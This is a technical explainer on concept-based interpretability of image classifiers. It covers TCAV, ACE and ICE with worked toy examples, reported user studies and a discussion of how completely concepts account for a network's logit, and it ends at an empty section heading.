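# Concept-based explanations of neural networks and their completeness

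## Background: concepts in a network's activations

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output through properties that people have words for, such as "wheel", "fur" or "striped", instead of single pixels or neurons. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) gives the example that the presence of wheels may help explain why a network classified a picture as a vehicle. This statement is about the network, and not just about vehicles, only if something inside the network corresponds to "wheel". Researchers look for it in the activations, the numbers that the network's intermediate layers compute. In this literature, a concept is a structure in those numbers (a cluster, a direction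 or a larger subspace) that someone proposes as a unit of explanation.

Even after we find such structures, a few concepts may look convincing but omit much of what drives the network's output, and a single direction may be too narrow to capture everything that belongs to one concept. Both problems are easier to state with some background on the older kind of explanation and a little geometry.

### What a heatmap leaves open

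A heatmap is a coloured overlay that shows how important each region of a picture is to the prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) ranks heatmaps as the most common way to present explanations that highlight image regions. One simple method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods send the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divide it among the inputs. Both approaches produce a separate map for each picture.

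An attribution heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) gives the example of three faces that a network had sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. All three heatmaps highlight the area around the eyes. The paper's closer analysis found that the network had responded to large irises and round eyes in the first face, to eyebrows and more visible white of the eye in the second, and to wrinkles and tear sacs in the third. Similarly, the heatmap for a bird, the Northern Flicker, marks the black eye and the red stripe on the head, but does not show whether their colour, their shape or both mattered. Heatmaps for other bird species also almost always highlighted the head or upper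 body.

Anyone who wants a general account of the network therefore has to look through many maps and guess what the bright regions have in common. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, warn that this invites confirmation bias, because viewers sort the regions into categories they already have in mind, and nothing ties those categories to the network's computation.

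Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people read heatmaps when the right answer was approximately known. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained several networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated whether it depended on the image or the words. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from two of these networks and rated the importance of the image and the caption. Their ratings put the two in the right order 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, described the result more strongly, saying that people given identical explanations confidently found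 evidence for contradictory conclusions.

Achtibat and colleagues report a similar result from their user study. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the picture, and asked people to judge from the explanations whether the border affected the prediction. With Integrated Gradients, a widely used heatmap method, participants spotted the border's influence in 53.7% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 49.7% of the others. They reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%. Participants who saw explanations from Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, did better, at 74.9% and 52.6%.

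Both teams were introducing a rival method, so their results call for some caution, and other studies are more favorable. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heatmaps helped people predict a network's output on new pictures, though only to 60.7% accuracy. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people and found that the benefit varied widely across three realistic scenarios. Why the benefit is often small remains unsettled. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises the possibility that some maps look meaningful to people but have no relation to the model. Heatmaps also cannot express a feature such as "red, whatever the shape" that has no region of its own. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) open *ConEx* with this complaint and propose a heatmap for each concept as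 the remedy.

### From picture to class score

Concept methods first split a trained classifier into two parts at a chosen layer. The feature extractor h turns an image x into activations, and the prediction head g turns those activations into class scores, so the full network is f(x) = g(h(x)). The split only determines which layer's activations are searched for concepts and does not change the network's behaviour.

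In a convolutional network, the type of classifier most of these papers study, the activations at such a layer form a feature map, a block of numbers with dimensions height × width × channels. Height and width form a coarse grid over the picture, and each channel holds the responses of one learned filter across that grid. The values of all channels at one grid location form that location's feature vector. For a picture of the usual size, the final feature map of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has a 7 × 7 grid and 2,048 channels, which makes 49 feature vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

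A toy version with a 2 × 2 grid and three channels is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the four feature vectors be (4, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 4) and (0, 0, 4). Many networks next apply average pooling, which takes the mean of each channel over the grid and here gives (2, 1, 2). The final linear layer holds, for each class, one weight per channel and a constant called the bias. With weights (3, 1, −1) and bias 0.5, the class score is

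3 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 0.5 = 5.5.

This number is the logit, the score of one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

Pooling and weighting are both linear, so their order does not matter. Weighting the four locations first gives 12, 8, 4 and −4, whose mean is 5, and adding the bias again gives a logit of 5.5. Those four values, laid over the picture, form a heatmap known as a class activation map. The heatmap keeps one number per location and discards the channel values behind it. For example, the first location's feature vector was (4, 0, 0), but (3, 3, 0) would also have given 12. Concept methods use the channel values themselves.

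Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) note in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that lower layers respond mainly to edges and textures, and higher layers to more abstract features. They use the last layer before pooling. The prediction head is linear there, so a given change in the pooled activations shifts the logit by the same amount for every picture. From an earlier layer, the head is usually nonlinear, and the same change can raise the logit for one picture and lower it for another.

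### Directions, projections and subspaces

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. The logit above is the bias plus the dot product (2, 1, 2) · (3, 1, −1) = 5. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so the length of (2, 1, 2) is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, if their dot product is zero.

A direction is a vector considered without regard to its length, so for convenience it can be scaled to length 1, as in u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of the activation (2, 1, 2) with u is 2, which measures how far the activation extends along u. Multiplying u by 2 gives the projection (1.2, 1.6, 0), the point on the line through u closest to the activation. Subtracting the projection from the activation leaves the remainder (0.8, −0.6, 2), which is orthogonal to u. If u represents the only named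 concept, the remainder is the part of the activation that the concept does not account for.

Since the head is linear, the logit splits in the same way. The projection contributes (1.2, 1.6, 0) · (3, 1, −1) = 5.2 and the remainder contributes −0.2, for a total of 5. The remainder is longer than the projection, about 2.24 against 2, so the single direction leaves out more than half of the activation's squared length, but it leaves out almost none of the logit. A direction can just as easily capture most of the squared length and little of the logit. Measuring how well concepts reconstruct the activations is therefore different from measuring how well they recover the output.

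The span of several vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, which is a subspace. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the plane of all activations whose third channel is zero. Projecting (2, 1, 2) onto that plane gives (2, 1, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The vectors orthogonal to a subspace form its orthogonal complement, which here is the line along the third channel. The plane contains u, and the projection onto it is closer to the activation than the projection onto u alone, but the remainder's contribution to the logit grows in size from −0.2 to −2.

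Directions that are not orthogonal overlap, so adding a vector's projections onto them can count the same part twice. For example, the vector (2, 1, 0) extends 2 units along (1, 0, 0) and 2 units along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), but adding 2 units of each gives (3.2, 1.6, 0). A weight of 1.25 on each direction gives the original vector. Nothing built into a network makes it store related properties, such as the parts of one animal, at right angles to each other, so methods that require contributions to add up have to account for the overlap.

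A single channel is also a direction, along its own axis in activation space. Representing a concept by a single channel is the simplest choice. Other concept methods use directions that combine several channels, or planes and larger subspaces.

### k-means and PCA

Two general-purpose procedures recur in concept discovery. The first, k-means, sorts vectors into k groups. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. On the four toy feature vectors with k = 2, it can settle on the groups {(4, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0)} and {(2, 2, 4), (0, 0, 4)}, with centres (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 4). Each vector is then described only by its group's label, so a location cannot belong partly to two concepts.

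Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for directions instead of groups. It subtracts the mean from all vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each vector gets a coordinate along every direction, and the first few coordinates are often enough to reconstruct it approximately. For the toy vectors, the first direction is about (0.53, 0, −0.85) and captures roughly 75% of the variance. It separates locations with a strong first channel from locations with a strong third. PCA thus allows mixtures, but its directions must be orthogonal and may combine plus and minus signs in ways that are hard to name. Neither procedure uses the class scores, so the patterns they find are common or variable in the activations but not necessarily important to the prediction.

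### TCAV: testing a concept that the user supplies

The field started with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from Kim and colleagues that tests whether a trained network's predictions for a class are sensitive to a concept. A person has to name the concept, because TCAV does not search for concepts itself. In their standard example, TCAV tests whether stripes matter for the class "zebra".

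The user first collects a set of pictures that show the concept, here striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and small sets can be enough. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. The feature extractor then turns every picture into activations at the chosen layer. In a convolutional network, Kim and colleagues flatten the feature map into one vector, with a separate entry for each channel at each location.

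The next step is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept pictures from those of the random ones. The classifier's boundary is flat, with most of the striped examples on one side. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Explainability* that such classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, so the separation is good but imperfect. The concept vector v is the normal of the boundary, the vector at right angles to it that points towards the concept examples. The papers call v a concept activation vector, or CAV.

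The method then takes pictures of the class, here zebras, and nudges the activations of each a tiny step along v. The rate at which the logit of class k changes is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v,

where ∇gₖ is the gradient, the list of the logit's sensitivities to each activation. A positive value means that a little more "striped" raises the zebra score for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of class pictures with a positive value:

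TCAV = (number of pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures of class k).

If the logit rises for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of S(x), so a large rise counts the same as a barely measurable one. At the last layer, the head is linear, so the gradient is the same for all pictures and the score can only be 0 or 1. With the toy weights (3, 1, −1), for example, a concept vector of (1, 1, 0) gives a dot product of 4, so every picture counts as positive and the score is 1. Intermediate scores appear only where the head is nonlinear.

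Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. The test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" had scored high for zebras at one layer. They also train relative concept vectors, which separate one concept from related ones instead of from random pictures. For instance, a relative vector can separate stripes from dots and mesh.

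In two well-known networks, TCAV scores showed plausibly that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and more uncomfortably that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In the caption experiment, where people with heatmaps did little better than chance, TCAV scores closely followed the approximate ground truth. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, one type of aneurysm had a high score at the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. This was consistent with the model's tendency to overrate the severity of mild cases.

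Nicolson and colleagues later described the method's weak points more precisely. They found that a vector learned from "striped" examples can also encode a related property, that vectors from different layers are not interchangeable, and that a vector may stand for stripes on the left of the picture rather than stripes in general. They recommend testing several layers and checking for overlap with related concepts, but do not advise against using concept vectors.

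In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N random pictures. Their experiments on images, text, tables and image–text models were consistent with this. The TCAV score often still varied between runs, because S(x) is close to zero for some class pictures and a very small change in v flips its sign. One run may return 0.7 and the next 0.5, which would lead a user to opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. Using more random pictures per run does not solve this problem, but averaging the scores of several independent runs reduces the variance.

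Even a perfectly stable TCAV score covers only concepts that someone thought to test. Kůr and colleagues therefore class TCAV as concept detection, as opposed to concept discovery, which works without labels. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones. Their alternative collects candidate concepts automatically by clustering pieces of images. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, found that a standard classifier used watermark lettering as evidence for "safe", "whistle", "mop" and several other classes. Few users would have collected watermark images to test for this.

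TCAV also doesn't estimate how much the tested concepts miss. Suppose that stripes, hooves and dry grass all score 0.9 for "zebra". Each score is a share of pictures rather than a share of the logit, so adding the scores doesn't show how much of the logit the concepts explain. A network that used only these three concepts could produce the same scores as one that relied mostly on a fourth, untested property. Kim and colleagues concede that an interpretation of this kind may fail to explain some aspects of a model. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) later proposed a way to measure how sufficient a given set of concepts is for explaining the model's predictions.

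## ACE: clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues designed Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) so that users don't have to choose the concepts themselves. ACE needs only a trained classifier and a few dozen images of one class. It cuts the images into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and treats each group as a candidate concept, which TCAV then scores. For the class "police van", TCAV rated tyres and the police logo as important, but not asphalt.

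ACE aims to find concepts that are meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if each example of it makes sense on its own and different people interpret it similarly, so a patch of tyre qualifies but a single pixel does not. It is coherent if its examples look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. It is important if its presence is necessary for correctly predicting the class. Ghorbani and colleagues call these properties a starting point and do not claim that the list is exhaustive. The list does not include a requirement that the concepts together account for the network's output.

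### From photographs to ranked clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 of these classes at random and took 50 training images from each.

ACE first cuts every image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. It uses SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which applies k-means to pixels. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains that SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. The cluster centres start evenly spaced over the image, and k-means then runs in this five-dimensional space. The position values keep the patches compact, and the colour values make their borders follow the outlines of objects.

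ACE runs SLIC three times per image, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. That makes 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class. Neural networks that label every pixel by object type would give cleaner segments, but they need more computation, and most cannot work at several resolutions. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted that some segments would be meaningless or would mix several things.

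The classifier expects images of a fixed size, so ACE fills the space around each segment with uniform grey and stretches the result to that size, ignoring its original proportions. The enlarged segment then goes through the network up to a late layer named "mixed_8", which produces one activation vector per segment. ACE measures the similarity of two segments by the straight-line distance between their vectors, because earlier research had found that this distance in the late layers of such networks tracks human perception of similarity. Of the layers that Ghorbani and colleagues tried, "mixed_8" gave the best compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

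Next, k-means sorts the vectors of one class into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops the others as outliers. It then keeps only clusters whose segments come from more than half of the 50 images, or come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or number more than 100. These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms, but this combination of k-means and filters worked best.

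The surviving clusters replace the picture sets that a TCAV user would collect by hand. TCAV computes a concept vector and a score for each cluster, and ACE ranks the clusters by score. A concept in ACE therefore has two forms: a cluster of segments that people can look at, and a single direction, the concept vector, that the score depends on. *FastCAV* (2025) replaced the usual linear classifier with a faster way of computing concept vectors and reported that the result was suitable for concept discovery with ACE.

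### What people recognise in the clusters

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. Participants answered correctly in 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others. By this test, ACE's clusters are about as uniform as hand-labelled ones, though both scores were too close to the maximum for a much larger difference to appear. The trimming also helped, because it had left only the segments most similar to each cluster's centre.

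In a test of whether ACE's concepts are meaningful, 30 participants saw that a concept's segments belonged together more reliably than they agreed on what the segments showed. They first chose the more meaningful of two options, four segments from one concept or four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and the two most common words covered 77% of the descriptions. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

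Some clusters had no clear theme, but Ghorbani and colleagues say these were rare and never among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. Others looked like duplicates. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and the paper leaves open whether the network represents them differently.

In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a browsing tool on top of ACE and extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes in a different network, GoogLeNet. For "tiger cat", many of the concepts were patches with no recognisable theme. The concept that counted most strongly against the class showed tiger stripes. The tool also listed eleven images labelled "tiger cat" that the network had classified as "tiger". All eleven appeared to show tigers, which suggests that they were mislabelled in the dataset.

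ACE scored lower in a 2026 test by Elisha and colleagues, who highlighted one concept in an image and asked 58 people to match it to one of five concepts from the same class. Participants chose correctly 58.5% of the time with ACE's concepts, against 20% for guessing, and the researchers counted 49.5% of the concepts as recognisable. For ConEx, the researchers' own method, the figures were 72.1% and 70.5%. Telling one dog concept from four others is harder than spotting an intruder, and closer to what a user of an explanation has to do.

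### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

ACE defines a concept's importance as its necessity for the prediction but measures it with the TCAV score, which reflects only sensitivity to tiny changes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore checked the ranking with two tests borrowed from research on pixel importance. In the addition test, they looked for the "smallest sufficient concepts", the smallest set that is enough for the network to predict the class. In the removal test, they looked for the "smallest destroying concepts", the smallest set whose deletion makes the prediction wrong.

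Both tests used 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. ACE segmented each image as before and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. The experimenters then added or deleted segments one concept at a time, starting with the most important, and recorded the network's accuracy. Adding the top five concepts brought accuracy to "within 80%" of its original level, which probably means about four-fifths of it. Deleting those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

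Deleting large parts of any picture will lower a classifier's accuracy, so the paper also plotted both tests with the concepts in random and in reverse order. That comparison does not hold the deleted area constant, so a concept that covers half the picture can lower accuracy more than one that covers a corner, whatever its score.

The addition test also cannot show that the list of concepts is complete, although it can show that a ranking puts influential regions first. Every segment of a test image is assigned to some concept, however poor the match, so adding back all the concepts restores the whole image and the original accuracy. This happens even if ACE never found a feature that the network relies on, because the segments showing that feature have been assigned to other concepts.

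In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of concepts matters to the network. They pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image and made 100 such images per class. For 20 classes, including "zebra" and "liner", the network classified more than 80% of the stitched images correctly. Accuracy was over 40% for more than half of the classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network could recognize the zebra class from patches of skin without a whole zebra, which agrees with other findings that such networks depend heavily on local texture. For classes with low accuracy, either the four concepts omit something or the arrangement matters, but the experiment cannot show which.

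In the best-known result, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them. An image made by stitching jerseys together also seemed to be enough for the network to classify it as "basketball".

Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, used ACE to look for such shortcuts in an Inception-V3 network they had retrained on leaf photographs. The network reached 95% accuracy on test images from 38 classes of healthy and diseased plants. Many of the results were reassuring. For black rot, diseased spots scored much higher than healthy parts of the leaf, and for healthy blueberry leaves, vein patterns scored high and the background scored low.

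ACE also returned concepts unrelated to disease. Images of apple scab tended to share a light purple background and images of spider mites on tomato a darker grey-brown one, and ACE returned these backgrounds as concepts. It also returned shadows next to the leaves, which resemble the dark spots of some diseases. In the classes that the network recognised worst, the top-scoring concepts were mostly background. The network may therefore be using backgrounds as a shortcut. Swapping them to see whether the predictions changed would be an easy test, but Amara and colleagues did not do this.

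### Where the steps lose information

SLIC uses only colour and position, so it would segment an image the same way for any network. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the resulting segments need not be meaningful to the model. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, go further and say that ACE explains regions of images rather than concepts inside the network. That seems slightly too strong, because ACE does use the network's activations to group and score the segments. But the network does not affect where the segment boundaries fall. If the network responds to the place where a wheel meets the road, and SLIC always cuts along that edge, no segment will contain the feature. A property that has no region of its own, such as the symmetry of a face, cannot become a segment, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE may not be able to find abstract concepts.

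Resizing also causes a problem because it greatly magnifies small segments. One of 80 segments covers about an eightieth of the picture, so stretching it to full size enlarges it roughly nine times in each direction. Training images rarely resemble an enlarged patch with a grey surround, so the network's activations may reflect the enlargement and the grey as well as the content. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares ACE's concepts for three classes with those of its own method, CRAFT, which works on rectangular crops, and warns that the choice of filler value can bias what ACE finds.

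Enlarging the pieces also removes information about their size. Ghorbani and colleagues present this as an advantage, since ACE recognised two car windows as the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. But it can be a serious fault in a factory, where, as Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, a hole in a metal part may be normal at one size and a defect at another. Their method cuts square patches, keeps those that a heatmap marks as relevant, and fills the input with repeated copies of each patch at its original scale. They report better results than ACE on three quality-control datasets.

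SPACE also prepares its random examples the same way as its concept examples. In ACE, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe it, the random examples come from a pool of random images. If those images lack the grey padding that surrounds the concept examples, the linear classifier can separate the two sets partly by the padding, and the concept vector will then point partly towards "grey border".

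It is hard to say how much harm the unnatural inputs do in practice. Elisha and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect by building ConEx's concept vectors in ACE's way and keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The score fell from 59.2 to 57.5 on a test that reveals the most important pixels first, and rose from 8.3 to 9.6 on the matching deletion test, where lower is better. These losses are modest, and some of the difference may come from other ways in which the two methods of building a vector differ.

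Direct comparisons of ACE with ICE, Zhang and colleagues' method of factorising activations, disagree. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly accuracy returns as concepts are added, with higher scores being better. On ImageNet, ACE scored 0.691 and ICE 0.908. When they removed concepts instead, ACE did slightly better than ICE, at 0.510 against 0.484, although they write in their summary that ACE did substantially worse than the factorisation methods on both tests. On COCO, another image collection, ICE did better on both. Elisha and colleagues found that ACE did slightly better than ICE on both addition and deletion in all five networks they tried.

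The results probably differ because the two teams removed different things. Elisha and colleagues masked regions of the image, which are the units ACE itself uses. Bhusal and colleagues define their scores by switching off concepts in a factorisation of the activations. ACE does not produce such a factorisation, so their figures for ACE are harder to interpret. Each team was also promoting its own method, which ranked first in that team's comparison.

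Clustering then assigns each segment to exactly one group. In the toy example with cluster centres (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 4), a segment with activation (2.1, 1, 1.8) belongs to the first cluster and one with (1.9, 1, 2.2) to the second, although the two are almost identical. Neither label shows that the segment lies nearly halfway between the centres. A superpixel that contains both fur and grass must also count as one or the other. Using three resolutions reduces this problem a little, because each pixel lies in three segments that may join three different concepts. But because these segments overlap, deleting one concept from an image can also delete parts of others, and ACE has no rule for dividing the credit among them.

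The filters remove the most material. With 25 clusters of at most 40 segments each, ACE keeps no more than 1,000 of the 7,250 segments of a class, or about 14%, even before it drops any whole clusters. Many of the discarded segments are surely redundant or meaningless, but others may show something that matters in only a few images. Ghorbani and colleagues want to exclude, for example, grass that appears in a single picture of a police van, because it is not typical of the class. The grass could still be why the network got that picture right or wrong. ACE does not report what share of the segments it dropped or how much they contributed to the logit, so a user who sees ten convincing concepts cannot tell whether they account for nearly all of the logit or a small part of it.

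## ICE: factorising activations with k-means, PCA or non-negative factors

Zhang and colleagues designed Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) to measure the loss that ACE does not report. ICE works on the feature map rather than on image segments, and approximates the feature vector at every location by a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. The approximation has the same shape as the original activations, so the prediction head can compute a class score from it. Comparing this score with the original shows how much the approximation loses.

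### How the logit splits into concepts

ICE takes images of one class and stacks the feature vectors from all images and all locations into a matrix V, one vector per row. For 100 images and the final feature map of ResNet-50, V has 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. A procedure that Zhang and colleagues call a reducer then finds two smaller matrices whose product approximates V:

V = SP + U.

Each row of P is a concept vector with one entry per channel. Each row of S holds one location's score for each concept, and U is the remainder. With ten concepts, ten numbers describe a location instead of 2,048. For a new image, ICE keeps P fixed and finds the scores that best reconstruct the new feature vectors. Recent methods still work this way, including the one in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026).

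At the last layer before pooling, the logit is linear in the activations and splits in the same way. Let s̄ᵢ be the mean score of concept i over the locations of an image, pᵢ its concept vector, ū the mean remainder, w the class weights and b the bias. Then

logit = Σᵢ s̄ᵢ (pᵢ · w) + ū · w + b.

The dot product pᵢ · w is the weight of concept i for the class, and it is the same for every image. Multiplying this weight by the concept's mean score in an image gives the concept relevance, the amount the concept contributes to that image's logit. If the head is nonlinear, Zhang and colleagues average the weight over many activations, and the sum is no longer exact.

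Take the concept vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a pooled activation of (2.5, 1.5, 2.5), class weights (1, 2, 1) and a bias of zero. The best scores are 2 and 1. They rebuild the activation as (2, 1, 3) and leave a remainder of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The concept weights are 2 and 3, so the logit is

2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 = 4 + 3 + 1 = 8,

where the last 1 comes from the remainder. The second concept has the larger weight, but the first contributes more to this image. The remainder holds only 5% of the activation's squared length and yet supplies an eighth of the logit.

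The reducer has to fit both scores at the same time because the concept vectors overlap in the third channel. Projecting onto each vector separately would give scores of 2.5 and 2. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as lengths of projections, which is accurate only if the concept vectors have length 1 and do not overlap.

An explanation that lists only the two concepts therefore accounts for 7 of the 8 points. Kůr and colleagues make the general point that ICE's relevances and the bias add up to the logit of the rebuilt activations, and that the reconstruction error bounds how far this logit can differ from the original.

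ICE illustrates each concept with the images that have the highest mean scores for it and highlights the regions where the score is high. The user still has to name the concept.

### Why non-negative factors only add

Zhang and colleagues compared three reducers. With k-means, each row of S has a 1 for the nearest cluster centre and zeros elsewhere. With PCA, scores can be positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the squared size of the remainder while keeping every entry of S and P non-negative. NMF suits many convolutional networks because their ReLU activation function replaces negative values with zero.

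With non-negative factors, concepts can add to an activation but cannot cancel each other. If one concept vector mixed the channels for "wheel" and "road", any positive score at a location with a wheel but no road would add road activity that the original activation lacks, and no other concept could subtract it. Separate vectors for wheel and road avoid this error if the two often occur apart. PCA can keep the mixed vector and correct the surplus with a negative score on another vector. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) credits Lee and Seung with demonstrating in 1999 that non-negativity encourages such additive parts.

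Only the activations have to be non-negative. Class weights can be negative, so a concept found by NMF may still lower the logit.

NMF can have more than one best solution. For example, the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly reconstruct the two-channel activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), but so do the concept vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). With class weights (1, 2), the logit of the first activation is 4. The first pair of concepts splits this logit into 2 and 2, and the second pair splits it into 4 and 0. Both explanations account for the whole logit, but the first attributes it to two concepts and the second to only one.

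Non-negative factorisation cannot be applied directly to activations that include negative values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, warns that shifting or otherwise preprocessing the activations to make them non-negative may distort their structure. Researchers therefore often use semi-non-negative factorisation, which keeps the scores non-negative but allows negative entries in the concept vectors. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applies this method to layers of language models.

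### Fidelity: PCA first, k-means last

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways. The first is the share of images for which the rebuilt activations lead to the same predicted class as the original ones. The second is the relative error of the logit, which is the total absolute difference between original and rebuilt logits divided by the total absolute size of the originals. They used one ResNet-50 for ImageNet and another for the CUB dataset, fitted a separate reducer for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 CUB bird species, and varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50.

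PCA had the best fidelity on both measures and k-means the worst. NMF came close to PCA, although the gap grew with the number of concepts. This order follows from the methods' constraints. For a given number of directions, PCA has the smallest squared reconstruction error of any linear approximation around the mean. NMF cannot use negative values, and k-means represents each location by a single centre.

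PCA also benefits from the mean activation, which it subtracts before factorising and adds back when reconstructing. Even with no concept directions, the mean would give every zebra picture the average zebra logit of the training images. Some of PCA's fidelity therefore comes from a vector that is not one of the concepts. NMF has no such offset, so its concepts must also account for the average activation.

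With 30 or more concepts, predicting from the rebuilt activations instead of the originals lowered accuracy by only 2–5% for both PCA and NMF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users who need exact explanations could accept this loss and use the approximate model as their classifier. The explanation would then have no remainder. But each reducer was specific to one class, so users would first have to choose which one to apply to an image of unknown class.

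### The human study

The reducer with the highest fidelity scored lowest in a study with human participants. Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people online and randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each of the three reducers in each of three combinations of network and dataset. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, each illustrated by five example images. The candidates all came from the same class and were the five with the highest weights among ten concepts. Guessing would give a score of 20% on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

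| Network and dataset | NMF | k-means | PCA | NMF vs k-means | NMF vs PCA | k-means vs PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | p = 0.159 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | p = 0.019 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.754 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | p = 1.00 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings. Its advantage over k-means was significant only on Inception-V3, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF concepts are at least as interpretable as k-means concepts. They also write that people understood k-means concepts better than PCA concepts, but this was true only for the two ResNet-50 networks, not for Inception-V3. The groups had only about 17 people each, so the study could have missed moderate differences. It also used k-means on feature vectors to represent ACE, leaving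 out ACE's segments and filters.

Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning. The reducers differed significantly only on the bird images, where similarity was 0.70 for both NMF and k-means and 0.59 for PCA.

The participants' judgements were a poor guide to either property. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the PCA group reported 78.3% confidence but matched 37.8% of the concepts correctly. The NMF group reported about the same confidence, 77.7%, and was right twice as often. Ratings of how complete the explanations seemed did not differ significantly between the reducers in any setting, even though k-means recovers the predictions much less well than PCA, so people evidently cannot tell how much of the prediction a set of concepts leaves out.

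### Why PCA keeps the prediction but is hard to read

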